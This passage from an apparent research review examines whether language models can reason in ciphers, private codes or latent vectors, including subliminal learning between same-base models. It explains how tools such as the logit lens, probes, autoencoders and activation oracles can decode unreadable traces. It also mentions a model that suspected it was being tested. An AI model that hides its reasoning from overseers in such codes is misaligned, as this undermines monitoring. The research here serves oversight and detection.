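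Reasoning in a cipher is harder than decoding one, because the model has to write every step in code, read it back and still solve the problem. *All Code, No Thought* (Guo, Sleight and Roger, 2025) tested this on maths problems with 28 ciphers and up to ten models, using both prompting and fine-tuning. Models often translated a cipher into English accurately but became much less accurate when they had to reason in it. The best ones could reason well in rot-13 but struggled with less familiar ciphers, and accuracy was higher for ciphers that are more common in pretraining data. More fine-tuning examples helped, but slowly. (The next section covers how researchers decoded a model trained to reason in rot-13.)

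In the LessWrong post *investigating encoded reasoning in llms*, prompts placed odd restrictions on the tokens a model could use in its reasoning. The model showed little sign of encoding useful steps in the permitted tokens, apart from a few cherry-picked transcripts. The post's best guess is that translating the reasoning and solving the problem compete for the model's limited computation.

Models can pick up a little of a new code from the prompt alone. *ICL CIPHERS* (2025) replaced some of the tokens in a prompt with others, using either a reversible or an irreversible code. Models did better with the reversible code across four datasets and six models, so they must have worked out part of it. But the difference was small, and a small advantage on one question falls far short of what a model would need to rely on a code for 300 steps.

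Familiarity also matters for programming languages and human languages. *EsoLang-Bench* tests models on deliberately strange programming languages such as Brainfuck, which need the same basic operations as ordinary languages but have 1,000 to 100,000 times less training data than Python. Models that scored 85–95% on standard coding tests scored 0–11% on these, and adding worked examples to the prompt made no significant difference. *When Models Reason in Your Language* found that getting models to reason in the user's language made the traces easier for the user to read but lowered accuracy. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) moved finished traces between versions of the same maths problems in different languages. Traces in languages with little training data lowered accuracy on questions in a well-represented language, while traces in well-represented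 languages could raise accuracy on questions in languages with little training data.

The cipher studies are from 2023 and 2025, and current models may do much better. Researchers also imposed the codes in these studies. A model would have had far more practice with a code that developed gradually during reinforcement learning, so it might compute more reliably in that code than in one requested in a prompt. Anyone who repeats the tests on a new model also needs to measure its score without a reasoning trace, because a model like GPT-6 Astra could score well without using the cipher to reason.

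### Codes private to one model

Anyone can look up how rot-13 works. A code could instead depend on the particular weights of one model, and the best evidence that text can carry information in this way comes from subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the usual procedure:

1. A prompt tells a "teacher" model that it loves cats, and then asks it to continue lists of numbers.
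2. A filter removes every reply that contains anything except three-digit numbers.
3. A "student" model, which never sees the prompt about cats, trains on the remaining lists.
4. Researchers ask the student for its favourite animal, and it often names cats much more than before.

Cloud and colleagues found that transferring a preference from teacher to student largely required both models to come from the same base model. Their explanation is that when two models start from the same weights, training the student to match the teacher's outputs also moves its weights towards the teacher's, so the student acquires the teacher's preference.

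Later experiments found some transfer between different models, but it was much weaker. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen student and a Llama student were trained on the same million lists from a Qwen model with a preference for cats. The Qwen student then named cats in 57–80% of its answers, and the Llama student did so in a few per cent. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) tested many pairings of small models. When the teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of students ended up with a stronger preference than any student in the control group, and the median increase among them was 35 percentage points. When the teacher and student had different starting weights and were trained on their data in a different order, 19% did, with a median increase of 0.8 points.

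In some models, most of the signal was simply a preference for certain numbers. Tang and colleagues recorded how often a biased teacher began its lists with each number, then filled new lists by drawing numbers at random with those frequencies. The new lists had no other pattern from the teacher, but they still produced 40–92% of the original effect in Pythia models and 5–36% in OLMo models, another open family.

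This transfer of a preference from teacher to student is also fragile. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen student on lists from a teacher that loved wolves. The student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers when it had the same system prompt as in training, but in only 12.9% when it had none, close to the 8.9% before training. In their experiments, the effect disappeared when they trained all the model's weights instead of a small set of added ones (LoRA). Tang and colleagues did see the effect after training all the weights of a small Pythia model, so LoRA can't fully explain it.

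Subliminal learning shows that one model can extract information from text that another model mostly misses. But the student model has to be fine-tuned on thousands of number lists to acquire one preference. A model that uses its reasoning trace as computational state has to recover a specific value from a few tokens, without any change to its weights. These experiments don't show that models can do this with a private code.

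### Handing a trace to another model

One way to look for a private code is to give a half-finished trace to other models. If only the original model and closely related models can continue from it, the trace may depend on something they share.

Models can use each other's readable traces. In *Reasoning that Travels*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave four weaker models complete traces from three stronger ones. On average, the weaker models came within 0.2 percentage points of the stronger models' accuracy on AIME competition maths and within 4 points on logic puzzles. However, a finished trace usually states the answer, so the weaker models could have copied it. When they had to answer AIME questions immediately from part of a trace, 94.5% of their first correct answers came at or after the point where the answer appeared. When they could continue reasoning, 88% of their first correct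 answers came before that point, so unfinished traces also helped.

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Relay*, compared models within and across families. They cut traces on competition maths problems at several points and had a smaller model finish them. These are the results for the latest cut, in per cent correct:

| Model that finished the trace | On its own | After Gemma-3-4B | After Llama-3.1-70B |
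|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 36.3 | 55.3 | 42.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.8 | 63.8 | 50.1 |

Lu and colleagues conclude that traces transfer better between models of the same family. The table doesn't support this, because the smaller Llama model scored higher than the smaller Gemma model whichever family had started the trace, and it also scored higher on its own. If we subtract the score each model got on its own, the smaller Gemma model gained more from both families' traces. These results show no sign of a shared family code, and there was little reason to expect one, since the traces were in ordinary English.

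Nobody seems to have published the same test on traces that are unreadable and also known to affect the answer. At least three models would need to continue each trace: the one that wrote it, one trained from the same base model, and an unrelated one of similar ability. Each model would also need to be scored with no trace, with an unreadable trace from another problem, and with a readable trace for the same problem. If the unrelated model gained as much as the original from readable traces but nothing from unreadable ones, a private code would be a reasonable explanation, though the style might just distract the unrelated model. If it gained as much from the unreadable traces as the original did, the code would not be private, and another language model might be able to help decode it.

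### Whether language is a specially good medium

The main argument for reasoning in plain language is that pretraining gives models a lot of practice at stating results in words and referring back to them. Results on ciphers, rare programming languages and less common human languages all fit this argument.

These results fit equally well with the explanation that models need a familiar format, rather than language in particular. Zhu, Wang and Sui's multiplication model lost no accuracy when its working contained only numbers and symbols, and the maze models learned a notation with no English in it. *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?* compared written formats on 40 types of algorithmic problem. Reasoning in code instead of English changed accuracy by 0.15 percentage points, while running the code raised it by 31.6 points. Models see a lot of code in pretraining, so this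 comparison doesn't test whether they would do as well in an unfamiliar format.

Another advantage of prose is that it repeats information. A model that writes "the carry is 2, so we add 2 to the next product" has stored the digit twice and recorded what it is for. If the model misreads one copy, it may still calculate correctly from the other. A compressed private code would save tokens partly by removing this repetition, so the model would need to be more accurate at each step to compensate.

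A vector can hold much more information than a token, and a few experiments have used vectors to store intermediate results. Zhu and colleagues trained a multiplication model in which latent tokens, each storing a complete number, replaced some of the numbers in the written working. On products of two five-digit numbers, this method did better than ordinary written working. It did less well on a second type of task, where the latent tokens had to store larger numbers.

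Computing in tokens rather than vectors can stop small errors from building up over a long computation. When a model picks one entry from a fixed vocabulary, any small error in its activations disappears, as long as it still picks the right entry. A model that feeds a vector straight into the next step passes the error on too. Digital recordings survive repeated copying better than analogue ones for the same reason. A private code made of tokens would have the same advantage, because it doesn't depend on the words having their ordinary meaning.

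## Reading unreadable tokens through the model's activations

A model that reasons in encoded text has to convert the text into a form it can compute with, then encode its output again, at every generation step. Anyone with the model's weights can record its activations and search them for the content of the reasoning without first breaking the code.

### The logit lens

Brauer and colleagues used the logit lens to find numbers at rows of dots. The method reuses the calculation with which a model picks its next token, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) writes as

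y = Softmax(LN(h_L) W_U)

Here h_L is the list of numbers at one position after the last layer, L. LN (layer normalisation) rescales the list to a standard size. W_U, the unembedding matrix, contains one vector for every vocabulary entry, and multiplying by it gives each entry a score. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, giving probabilities that add up to one. For a three-word vocabulary with scores of 3, 1 and 0, the probabilities would be 84%, 11% and 4%.

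The logit lens applies the same calculation to the activations after an earlier layer, ℓ:

p_ℓ = Softmax(LN(h_ℓ) W_U)

This gives the words the model would predict if it stopped at layer ℓ. It often works because every layer adds to the same list of numbers, so the list may already point towards a word well before the last layer. The method comes from a 2020 blog post by nostalgebraist, who later reran the R1 study.

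The lens needs the model's weights but no training. In a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, with 8,192 numbers per position and about 128,000 vocabulary entries, the lens takes about a billion multiplications per layer and position. Generating a token takes roughly 70 billion, so reading one layer adds very little computation, and reading all 80 takes about as much as running the model again.

The logit lens outputs only single vocabulary entries, so an idea that takes several tokens to write shows up as a fragment or not at all. The unembedding matrix is also fitted to the last layer, and earlier layers can represent information differently. A variant called the tuned lens trains a small correction for each layer. With either version, nonsense output is only weak evidence that the activations contain nothing useful.

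### Probes

A probe looks for one property that the researcher has chosen in advance. The usual kind computes

P(property) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

where h is the activation, and w (a list of weights) and b (a single number) come from fitting the formula to labelled examples. Suppose someone suspects that an unreadable trace keeps track of whether a running total is even. They could fit a probe on readable traces in which the total is written out, then apply it to the unreadable ones.

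Using a probe takes one multiplication for each number in the activation, so it can be run on every token of a long trace. Most of the effort goes into collecting the labels. A probe can find only what its maker thought to look for. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it.

### A model trained to reason in rot-13

In *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, Fang and Marks (2025) tried both tools on a model that reasoned in a code they had chosen, so they could check the results. They first asked existing open models to reason in rot-13, but none could do it legibly, even when asked for the capital of Hawaii. This fits the finding in *All Code, No Thought* that models often reason poorly in ciphers.

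They therefore trained a model to reason in rot-13. They started with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, a 70-billion-parameter reasoning model, and had it respond to 100,000 prompts that people had sent to chatbots. They converted the reasoning in each response to rot-13, left the answers in English, and fine-tuned the model on the 85,500 samples that remained after filtering. Training took about 25 hours on five high-end GPUs.

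The test had 50 questions, each asking for the capital of the state in which a famous person was born or died. One described the person only as the first American woman in space, so the model had to identify Sally Ride, then California, then Sacramento. Fang and Marks translated the traces back into English and, allowing for small misspellings, found the right person in 73.5% of them and the right state in 83.7%. (These percentages match 36 and 41 out of 49 traces, so one trace may be missing from the count.) The final answer was right 72% of the time.

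That last figure may be too low, because the answer key has mistakes. It lists Ralph Bunche's birthplace as Georgia instead of Michigan and Ken Kesey's as Oregon instead of Colorado. The mistakes don't affect the decoding results, since Fang and Marks compared each decoding with the content of the trace, not with the answer key.

The lens gave the English translations of the words in a coded trace low probability at layer 40, the highest probability around layer 58 of 80, and lower probability again after that. At the layers where it worked best, the lens printed English words while the model was writing rot-13.

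They then built a pipeline to decode whole traces without using the cipher:

1. Generate a coded trace and save the activations.
2. Apply the lens at each token, keep the most likely entry, and drop repeats. Repeats are common because rot-13 words break into several tokens.
3. Tell a small Llama model with 8 billion parameters that the resulting list is a corrupted transcript, and ask it to reconstruct the original paragraph.
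4. Ask a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to rate, from 0 to 10, how closely the reconstruction matches the true trace in English.

The first baseline was the score for transcripts from two randomly chosen questions, which is useful because the 50 questions are so similar that any two traces will share a lot of wording. The second was the score when the grader saw the raw rot-13.

Reconstructions from layer 58 scored far higher than those from layer 40. Averaging layers 54 to 62 hardly improved on layer 58 alone. The largest further gain came from keeping only the tokens whose lens scores passed a threshold. This removes most of the noise because it drops the many positions where no token scores clearly above the rest.

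The filter can also remove information. For a question about the president in 1905, the filtered transcript includes "Roosevelt", "New York" and "Albany", but gives the year only as "190". The model's vocabulary splits 1905 into "190" and "5", and the second token never passed the threshold. The full year was readable before filtering, since rot-13 leaves digits unchanged. A lost digit would matter much more in a trace that adds up numbers.

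The grader's score measures overall similarity, so a reconstruction with one wrong value could still score well. The paraphrasing model may also have supplied some facts itself. Given "capital", "New York" and "state", it can write "Albany" without reading it from the activations. Brauer and colleagues found the same problem when their judge named numbers they had removed from its list. A baseline that gives the paraphraser only the question would show how much of the score comes from guessing.

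### Why the English was still there

Fang and Marks also made probes without any labelled examples. To look for Sally Ride, they recorded the model's activations at the end of a short text containing only her name, and subtracted its activations for random words. They then measured how similar the result was to the activations at each token of the coded trace. The similarity was highest where the coded text was about her, and the difference from a random control was largest around layer 20.

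The probe and lens results suggest that coded text about Sally Ride first produces activations similar to those for her name in English, around layer 20, and that the model has selected an English word by layer 58. The remaining 22 layers presumably convert that word to rot-13.

Multilingual models work in a similar way. *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (2024) reports that sentences with the same meaning in different languages have similar activations in the middle layers, and that the lens can decode these activations into the language that dominated the model's training. Interventions in English can also change how a model handles text in another language, so the shared representation affects the output. A model that translates between English and Chinese near its first and last layers could handle rot-13 the same way.

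The training method made this outcome more likely. The coded traces were translations of the model's own English reasoning, so the model could keep reasoning as before and learn only to translate the result. Fang and Marks used LoRA, which makes a limited change to the weights, and did not train the unembedding matrix that the lens depends on. They acknowledge that their approach may have preserved much of the original model's activation space.

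A code that develops during reinforcement learning has no English original. Fang and Marks warn that such a code could be more complex than rot-13 and might not map easily onto English, and that the model's activations might also be less aligned with English. If GPT-5's "marinade" stands for a familiar idea, the lens might show that idea in the middle layers, but it might show only "marinade" or loosely related words if the token marks a state of the search that has no English name. The rot-13 study is strong evidence that the lens can decode a simple cipher learned by imitation, but it provides little evidence about codes that models develop themselves.

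### Natural language autoencoders

The lens gives one token at a time, and a probe tests for one property. Verbalisers are language models that describe activations in sentences. They work on the activation directly, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), while some other methods first break it into components.

Anthropic's version is the natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. It has two modules, both made from copies of the model under study:

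- The verbaliser receives one activation in place of a word in its prompt, and writes four or five short passages about it.
- The reconstructor sees only those passages and tries to recover the original activation. It is cut off at the layer the activation came from. Reading a description of an activation puts the network into a different state from the one described, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out, so a further learned calculation converts that state into an estimate.

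Training rewards the pair for making the estimate close to the original. Nobody has to know what the activation means, because a description that leaves out something important should lead to a worse reconstruction. The error is the average squared distance between the original h and the estimate ĥ:

Error = average of |h − ĥ|²

The usual score compares this with the error from always guessing the average activation, h̄:

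Variance explained = 1 − (average of |h − ĥ|²) / (average of |h − h̄|²)

A score of 0 is no better than guessing the average, and 1 is perfect. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This objective doesn't require readable English. In early experiments, some pairs began producing garbled text while their reconstructions kept improving, so they had developed an unreadable code. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both modules on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 had written of the text leading up to each activation. This brought the score to about 0.3–0.4 before the main training began.

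They also checked the finished descriptions for hidden information, using edits like those other researchers apply to reasoning traces. Rewording the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly, so the reconstructor was relying mostly on the descriptions' ordinary meaning.

Five further tests measured whether a description included something the researchers expected the activation to contain, such as a user trait that the conversation implied. The autoencoders for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 improved on these tests during training, though sometimes only slightly. Opus 4.6's, for example, went from 83% to 86% on a classification test. A language model that could read the whole input would probably do well on all five tests, so the results show that training helps, but not that autoencoders reveal anything that couldn't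 be inferred from the text.

Interventions provide better evidence. Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description at the line break mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, along with related words. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activations. At a suitable strength, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, although the method worked only about half the time.

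### Invented details

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the descriptions contain false claims about the text "at a substantial rate", with no clear improvement during training. For example, one description of a text about Korean historical records named a source, the Joseon Wangjo Sillok, that the text did not mention.

The researchers found some patterns that help a reader decide which claims to trust. Claims about the general theme were true more often than names, quotations and other details. Claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were also more reliable. Deleting a true claim usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to check individual claims. All these patterns concern claims about the input, which the researchers could check. It is unknown whether they also hold for claims about the model's reasoning.

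This is a problem for anyone decoding a trace, because a carried digit or a running total is the kind of detail that descriptions get wrong. A high reconstruction score is little help, because most of the variation between activations comes from large differences such as topic, language and style. A description could explain 70% of the variation without specifying whether a carry was 2 or 4.

Descriptions can also leave out important things. In one safety test, Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote that it suspected it was being tested, but the descriptions didn't mention this suspicion, even at tokens next to the statement. What they miss can also depend on the layer. In another experiment, an autoencoder trained on a layer just before the middle of a model picked up a concept that one trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through missed.

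Autoencoders are more useful for suggesting what to look for. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned that language long before the model wrote in it, and sometimes before the prompt contained any plausible clue. This led the researchers to look for and find faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the answer. The same approach might explain why a trace suddenly changes language.

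Autoencoders take a lot of compute to train and run. The main training stage for Gemma-3-27B, an open Google model, took a day and a half on 16 GPUs, or about 576 GPU-hours. Each description is roughly 500 tokens long, so describing every token of a 10,000-token trace would produce five million tokens of text. In practice, researchers have to choose which tokens to examine. For some open models, they can skip the training because Neuronpedia (2026) hosts trained autoencoders with a public interface.

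### Activation oracles and later tools

An activation oracle answers a specific question about activations, such as "Is the model adding or multiplying here?" In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen, Chua and colleagues trained copies of several models on about a million examples with known answers. These included questions about hidden instructions, yes-or-no questions about a text, and questions about which words came just before or after an activation. Training an oracle takes 10 GPU-hours for an 8-billion-parameter model and 90 for a 70-billion-parameter one, much less than training an autoencoder.

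One of their tests comes close to decoding an unreadable trace. A Llama model had learned to follow instructions without revealing them, and it received the instructions in base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters, digits and a few symbols. The oracle identified the instruction from the model's activations 59% of the time. The best earlier method that used the model's internals scored 52%. It was based on the logit lens, which needs no training. On a different test, in which models hid a secret word, the oracle scored 21% and the best earlier internal method scored 4%.

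Coded instructions are easier to read than coded reasoning because the model has to interpret the whole instruction to follow it, while a reasoning step may involve a value that matters for only a few tokens.

Oracles answer even when they have little information, and Karvonen and colleagues warn that these answers are often wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also trained oracles, and found that rephrasing a question could change scores by 10%. They place more weight on a description that mentions Russian unprompted than on an oracle's "yes" to a question about Russian, because the question suggests an answer.

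An oracle can also be right for the wrong reason, because it may reconstruct the text around an activation and answer from that text. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) says this problem, known as text inversion, makes oracles hard to evaluate. The original question for a coded trace is usually in plain English, so an oracle might recover the question, solve it, and report steps that the model never took.

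A negative answer isn't conclusive either. According to *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026), a fine-tuned oracle can fail to report a concept that a probe or the logit lens still finds in its activations.

Later tools address some of these problems:

- *Building Better Activation Oracles* gives the oracle activations from several layers and tokens at once, and trains it on text that the model under study wrote itself.
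- *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) scores phrases as well as single tokens, which gets around a basic limit of the logit lens.
- *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) first turns the activation into text without seeing any question, which makes it harder for a question to suggest the answer. It also found that a small 4-billion-parameter model could learn to decode larger models' activations better than verbalisers built from those larger models.

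The model that produced an unreadable trace may be a fine-tuned one with no autoencoder of its own. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, found that an autoencoder trained on the original model usually still works after light fine-tuning. They tested models fine-tuned to hint at a secret word but never say it. They recovered the word for most of these models by subtracting the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and verbalising the difference. On similar models, *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) verbalised the fine-tuned model's activations directly, and the descriptions named the word at 14% to 27% of positions. Subtraction might also help when a model's traces became unreadable after further training, if the earlier version is available.

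### Traces that became unreadable on their own

No published study appears to have applied the logit lens, an activation oracle or an autoencoder to reasoning traces that became unreadable by accident. The rot-13 model learned rot-13 from converted text, and researchers supplied the base64 instructions. The language switching was accidental, but it occurred in the model's answers, which were in ordinary Russian or Spanish.

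The experiment is possible because *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* examined some models with public weights, including R1-Zero and QwQ. Researchers would have to run the models themselves to record activations, which would also avoid the outside hosting that raised doubts about the R1 results.

A sensible first test would use odd text whose meaning is already known. For example, DeepSeek-V3.2 shortens "Dog" to "Dg" in its puzzle traces. If the lens shows "Dog" in the middle layers while the model writes "Dg", the lens can decode at least one abbreviation that a model developed without being taught a code. If it doesn't, there is less reason to trust the lens on words that nobody understands. Only OpenAI can run such tests on o3 and GPT-5, which produced the strangest vocabulary.

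### Decoding latent steps

Models such as Coconut feed vectors back in instead of words, so researchers can only look for their reasoning in the activations. Studies of these models also help show how well the lens works on state that was never written as text.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, studied Coconut and a related method, CODI, in two small models, GPT-2 Small and Llama-3.2-1B. Each model took six latent steps before answering. They first tested whether these steps mattered by cutting them short. On two sets of logic puzzles, the models almost always reached the same answer without any of the steps. Models that reasoned in words needed 47% to 98% of their reasoning to reach the same answer.

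They also trained models that could answer immediately, after latent steps, or after written reasoning, so that all three modes had the same training. On the logic puzzles, immediate answers and latent steps scored within half a percentage point of each other. The original advantage of latent reasoning therefore came from training rather than the latent steps. *The Illusion of Superposition in Latent CoT via Soft Thinking* similarly reports 96.6% accuracy for a Coconut model with no latent steps.

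On school arithmetic, cutting the latent steps short did change the answers. But in the four models with three modes, latent steps raised accuracy over immediate answers by at most 5.9 points, and in two of them they lowered it slightly. A model can therefore come to depend on its latent steps without solving many more problems because of them.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe decoded the steps on arithmetic problems by applying the lens to each latent vector and keeping the top ten entries. In one problem, Carmen takes 10 minutes for each of 3 crosswords and 5 minutes for each of 8 sudokus. The correct working is 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40, and 30 + 40 = 70. In the entries decoded from Coconut's latent vectors, 30, 40 and 70 appeared in that order, each ranked first.

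A search program then looked for a complete correct solution in these lists, working backwards from the answer. These are the percentages of problems in which it found one:

| | Solution found |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 65–93 |
| Wrong answers | 24–36 |
| Best of five solutions borrowed from other problems | 2–8 |

The ranges cover different models, and the program could take numbers from the question as well as from the latent vectors. Using only the latent vectors, it found a solution for 65% of correct answers in the Coconut version of GPT-2 but only 8% to 17% in the other three models. Those three mostly stored results rather than the numbers used to compute them.

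Longer problems were harder to decode. In the workshop version of the study, Dilgren and Wiegreffe found a solution for 99% of the two-step problems that the GPT-2 Coconut model got right, but for only 38% of the 13 five-step problems it got right. Some failures came from the method, which could miss decimals and long numbers because they take several tokens, and could miss valid solutions that weren't on the researchers' list.

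Their second method doesn't need a known solution. It takes the lens's top number at each latent step and lists the calculations that could have produced it. To test a candidate, it changes one number in the question. If the first step is 10 × 3, changing 10 minutes to 11 should change the 30 to 33. For the GPT-2 Coconut model, this produced a complete solution for 93% of correct answers when each step had to pass one of three such tests, and for 67% when it had to pass all three. Someone decoding an unreadable trace could use the same test, since a proposed calculation determines exactly how the decoded value should change when the question is altered.

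Finding a number in a latent vector doesn't prove that the model uses it, as Dilgren and Wiegreffe say themselves. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) makes this objection to latent-reasoning research more generally, and *The Weight of Silence* argues from interventions on a chess model that its trained weights matter more than its latent thoughts. (Researchers test whether a model uses a value by changing it, which the next section covers.)

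The good decoding results may also depend on how the models learned. Coconut and CODI both learn from written solutions, so we would expect their vectors to resemble words and numbers. Dilgren and Wiegreffe caution that the lens may not work on models that learn latent reasoning in pretraining. The results from the rot-13 model may not apply to such models either, because it also learned from reasoning that began as readable text.

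### Which method to try first

| Set-up cost | What you get | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| **Logit lens:** none | Ranked vocabulary entries | Single tokens only, and poor in early layers |
| **Probe:** labelled examples | A score for one property | Finds only what you look for |
| **Activation oracle:** 10–90 GPU-hours | An answer to your question | Guesses, and the question can suggest the answer |
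| **Autoencoder:** about 576 GPU-hours for 27 billion parameters, plus initial training | A few short passages per token | Invents details |

All of these methods require the model's weights, so if the weights aren't public, only the developer can use them. If the text looks like shorthand, a known cipher or another language, an outsider can try to translate it directly or have a second model try. Otherwise, an outsider can only edit the trace and compare the model's answers.

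When you have the model's weights but don't know how the text is encoded, the logit lens is the best first choice. It needs no training, did nearly as well as an oracle on the base64 test, and doesn't add plausible sentences of its own. It helps to test the lens on a readable trace from the same model first, because if it can't recover plain English there, a failure on the unreadable trace means little. All layers are worth checking on a short passage, since layer 58 was best for one 70-billion-parameter model and one cipher, but the best layer may be different for another model. Raw output is worth keeping alongside any paraphrase so that readers can see which words came from the activations.

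A probe is the better choice when there is a specific value to look for and the model also produces readable traces on the same kind of problem. The readable traces supply the labels, and a probe can pick up a value such as "the total is even" that doesn't correspond to any one word.

If the lens gives only fragments, an existing autoencoder for the model, or for the one it was fine-tuned from, may help. Its descriptions are most useful for finding themes that recur over several tokens, which then suggest what to probe for. An oracle is more useful when there is a specific question but no labelled examples. Asking the same question about an unrelated trace shows how often the oracle would output yes regardless of the trace.

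The first test for latent steps is to remove them and see whether the answer changes. If it does, the top ten lens entries at each remaining step are a good place to start reading.

If all of these methods fail on a trace that clearly affects the answer, one could continue training an autoencoder on activations from the unreadable traces, though no one has reported trying this further training. Its main stage needs no labels or translations, so one doesn't have to know the code. However, the method can only recover what the verbaliser can express in English.

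## Following a stored value across many generation steps

The logit lens, probes and verbalisers all read activations at individual token positions. Suppose a probe finds the number 14 halfway through an unreadable trace. The model might be computing 14 at that point, reading back a 14 it wrote earlier, or copying one from the question, and it might never use the number again. Showing that the trace stores 14 requires following the number from the step that produced it to a step that uses it.

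### Write, find and use

A stored value goes through four events:

1. At one generation step, the model computes the value.
2. It writes a token that stands for the value.
3. At a later step, attention finds that token and copies information from its position.
4. The model combines that information with something else to compute a new value.

The evidence for each event is in a different place. If the model is about to write a value, that value should be readable in the later layers at the position just before the new token. Zhu and colleagues saw this in a grid problem, which they studied alongside long multiplication. The task is to move from the top left corner to the bottom right, going only right or down, along the path with the largest sum. The model stores the best total for each cell and uses it to calculate the totals for adjacent cells. A probe at the preceding position could not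 read the next total in the early layers, but its accuracy rose sharply around layer 20.

The model finds a stored value using attention heads, units that run in parallel within each layer, each with its own queries, keys and values. In *Iteration Head*, Cabannes, Arnal and colleagues (2024) observed heads that do this, called iteration heads, developing in small transformers learning to reason step by step. The survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026) gives the example of a loop counter, where an iteration head attends to "Step 4" when the model is about to write "Step 5".

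Levy and colleagues leave four questions open:

- How does a model decide what to write at each step?
- What information do the tokens encode at different points in the sequence?
- Does the code stay the same throughout a problem, and from one problem to the next?
- How does information spread through the sequence?

Following one value through all four events shows what one token encodes and where that information goes next. Testing whether the code stays the same requires repeating this at several points in a trace and on several problems. It is harder to learn what determines which values a model writes, because the values it computes but doesn't write appear only in its activations.

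### A procedure for tasks with known state

The easiest tasks to start with are those for which an ordinary program can list the correct value after every step, such as keeping a running total or playing a shell game, in which the player tracks which cup hides which object as someone swaps the cups. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026) turns the shell game into Python sessions that shuffle variables and print their values at chosen intervals. He and colleagues used the task of rearranging five objects, which belongs to the hardest class of state-tracking problems. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) suggests that tasks of intermediate difficulty may be closer to those models encounter in practice.

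The procedure has five steps:

1. List the true value after each step of the task.
2. Find where the model's activations reveal each value. Fit probes at several layers and positions on many problems, and test them on new ones.
3. Change one value. Replace its token, delete everything after it, and let the model continue. If the later text stays, it still contains results computed from the old value.
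4. Before running the model, write down what every later value should become, then compare.
5. Restore the original token, block attention to it from later positions, and check whether the model can still continue correctly.

Suppose the task starts at 17 and has five operations, and we change the value after the second one from 14 to 15.

| Operation | True value | Predicted value after the change |
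|---|---|---|
| Add 5 | 22 | 22 |
| Subtract 8 | 14 | 15 |
| Multiply by 3 | 42 | 45 |
| Add 6 | 48 | 51 |
| Subtract 20 | 28 | 31 |

In an unreadable trace, the model might write "vantage" where the 14 should be. To find its word for 15, we can run a matched problem that subtracts 7 instead of 8. If the model writes "gloom" there, we replace "vantage" with "gloom" in the original trace and let the model continue.

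An answer of 31 would be good evidence that "gloom" stands for 15, because the multiplication turns a change of 1 into a change of 3. Substituting words for 16 and 20 would make the test stricter. The answers should then be 34 and 46, since the answer is 14 less than three times the stored value.

If the model still answers 28, it may have recomputed the 14 from the question or used another copy of it. If the later values are 45, 51 and then 28, the model used the stored value for two steps and then recovered the original total some other way. If the later values follow no pattern, the word may stand for something other than the total, or the edit may have disrupted the model.

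The change also has to be large enough to affect more than the next step. Zhu and colleagues changed a carry from 2 to 4 in 8493 × 7, which changed only one digit of the product. The next column was 63 plus the carry, and both 65 and 67 produce a carry of 6, so the edit tested only one step. A carry of 7 would have made that column 70, produced a carry of 7 and changed the product to 59501.

### Tokens as variables

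Zhu and colleagues compare reasoning tokens to the variables in a computer program, which hold values that later instructions use. They replaced one random number in each trace and simulated the result of working correctly from that point. They counted an intervention as successful only if the model's output matched the simulation. The success rate was decent on both tasks but clearly lower on multiplication than on the grid task.

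Shortcuts, such as copying a number when multiplying it by 1, caused the largest share of the failures. In 7967 × 1000, changing a carry from 0 to 9 altered the next digit but not the product. In other failures, the model miscopied a partial product or added the partial products incorrectly. Because a value can influence the next token without affecting the answer, the procedure checks every later value.

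They also tested how much computation a model can do between stored values. In the grid problem, they merged neighbouring values so that the model had to do up to three compare-and-add operations per token instead of one. It still handled one- and two-digit numbers, but its accuracy on larger numbers fell almost to zero. This helps with decoding because it limits how much computation is likely to be missing between two values in the trace. The limit will be higher for models larger than this one, which had 1.5 billion parameters.

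### A complete circuit in a small model

Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*, traced almost the whole process in small GPT-2-style models. In one task, the model reads a list of rearrangements of five objects and writes the state after applying each one. The task has 60 possible states.

To find the parts that mattered, they used activation patching: they copied the activations of one component from a run with a different correct state and measured how the output changed. Attention heads brought the current move to the position of the previous state, which was the last token written. The model therefore did not have to search for its stored value, only for the move to apply to it. The MLPs in the last few layers then worked out the new state. (An MLP is the part of a layer that transforms each position separately, and its individual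 units are called neurons.)

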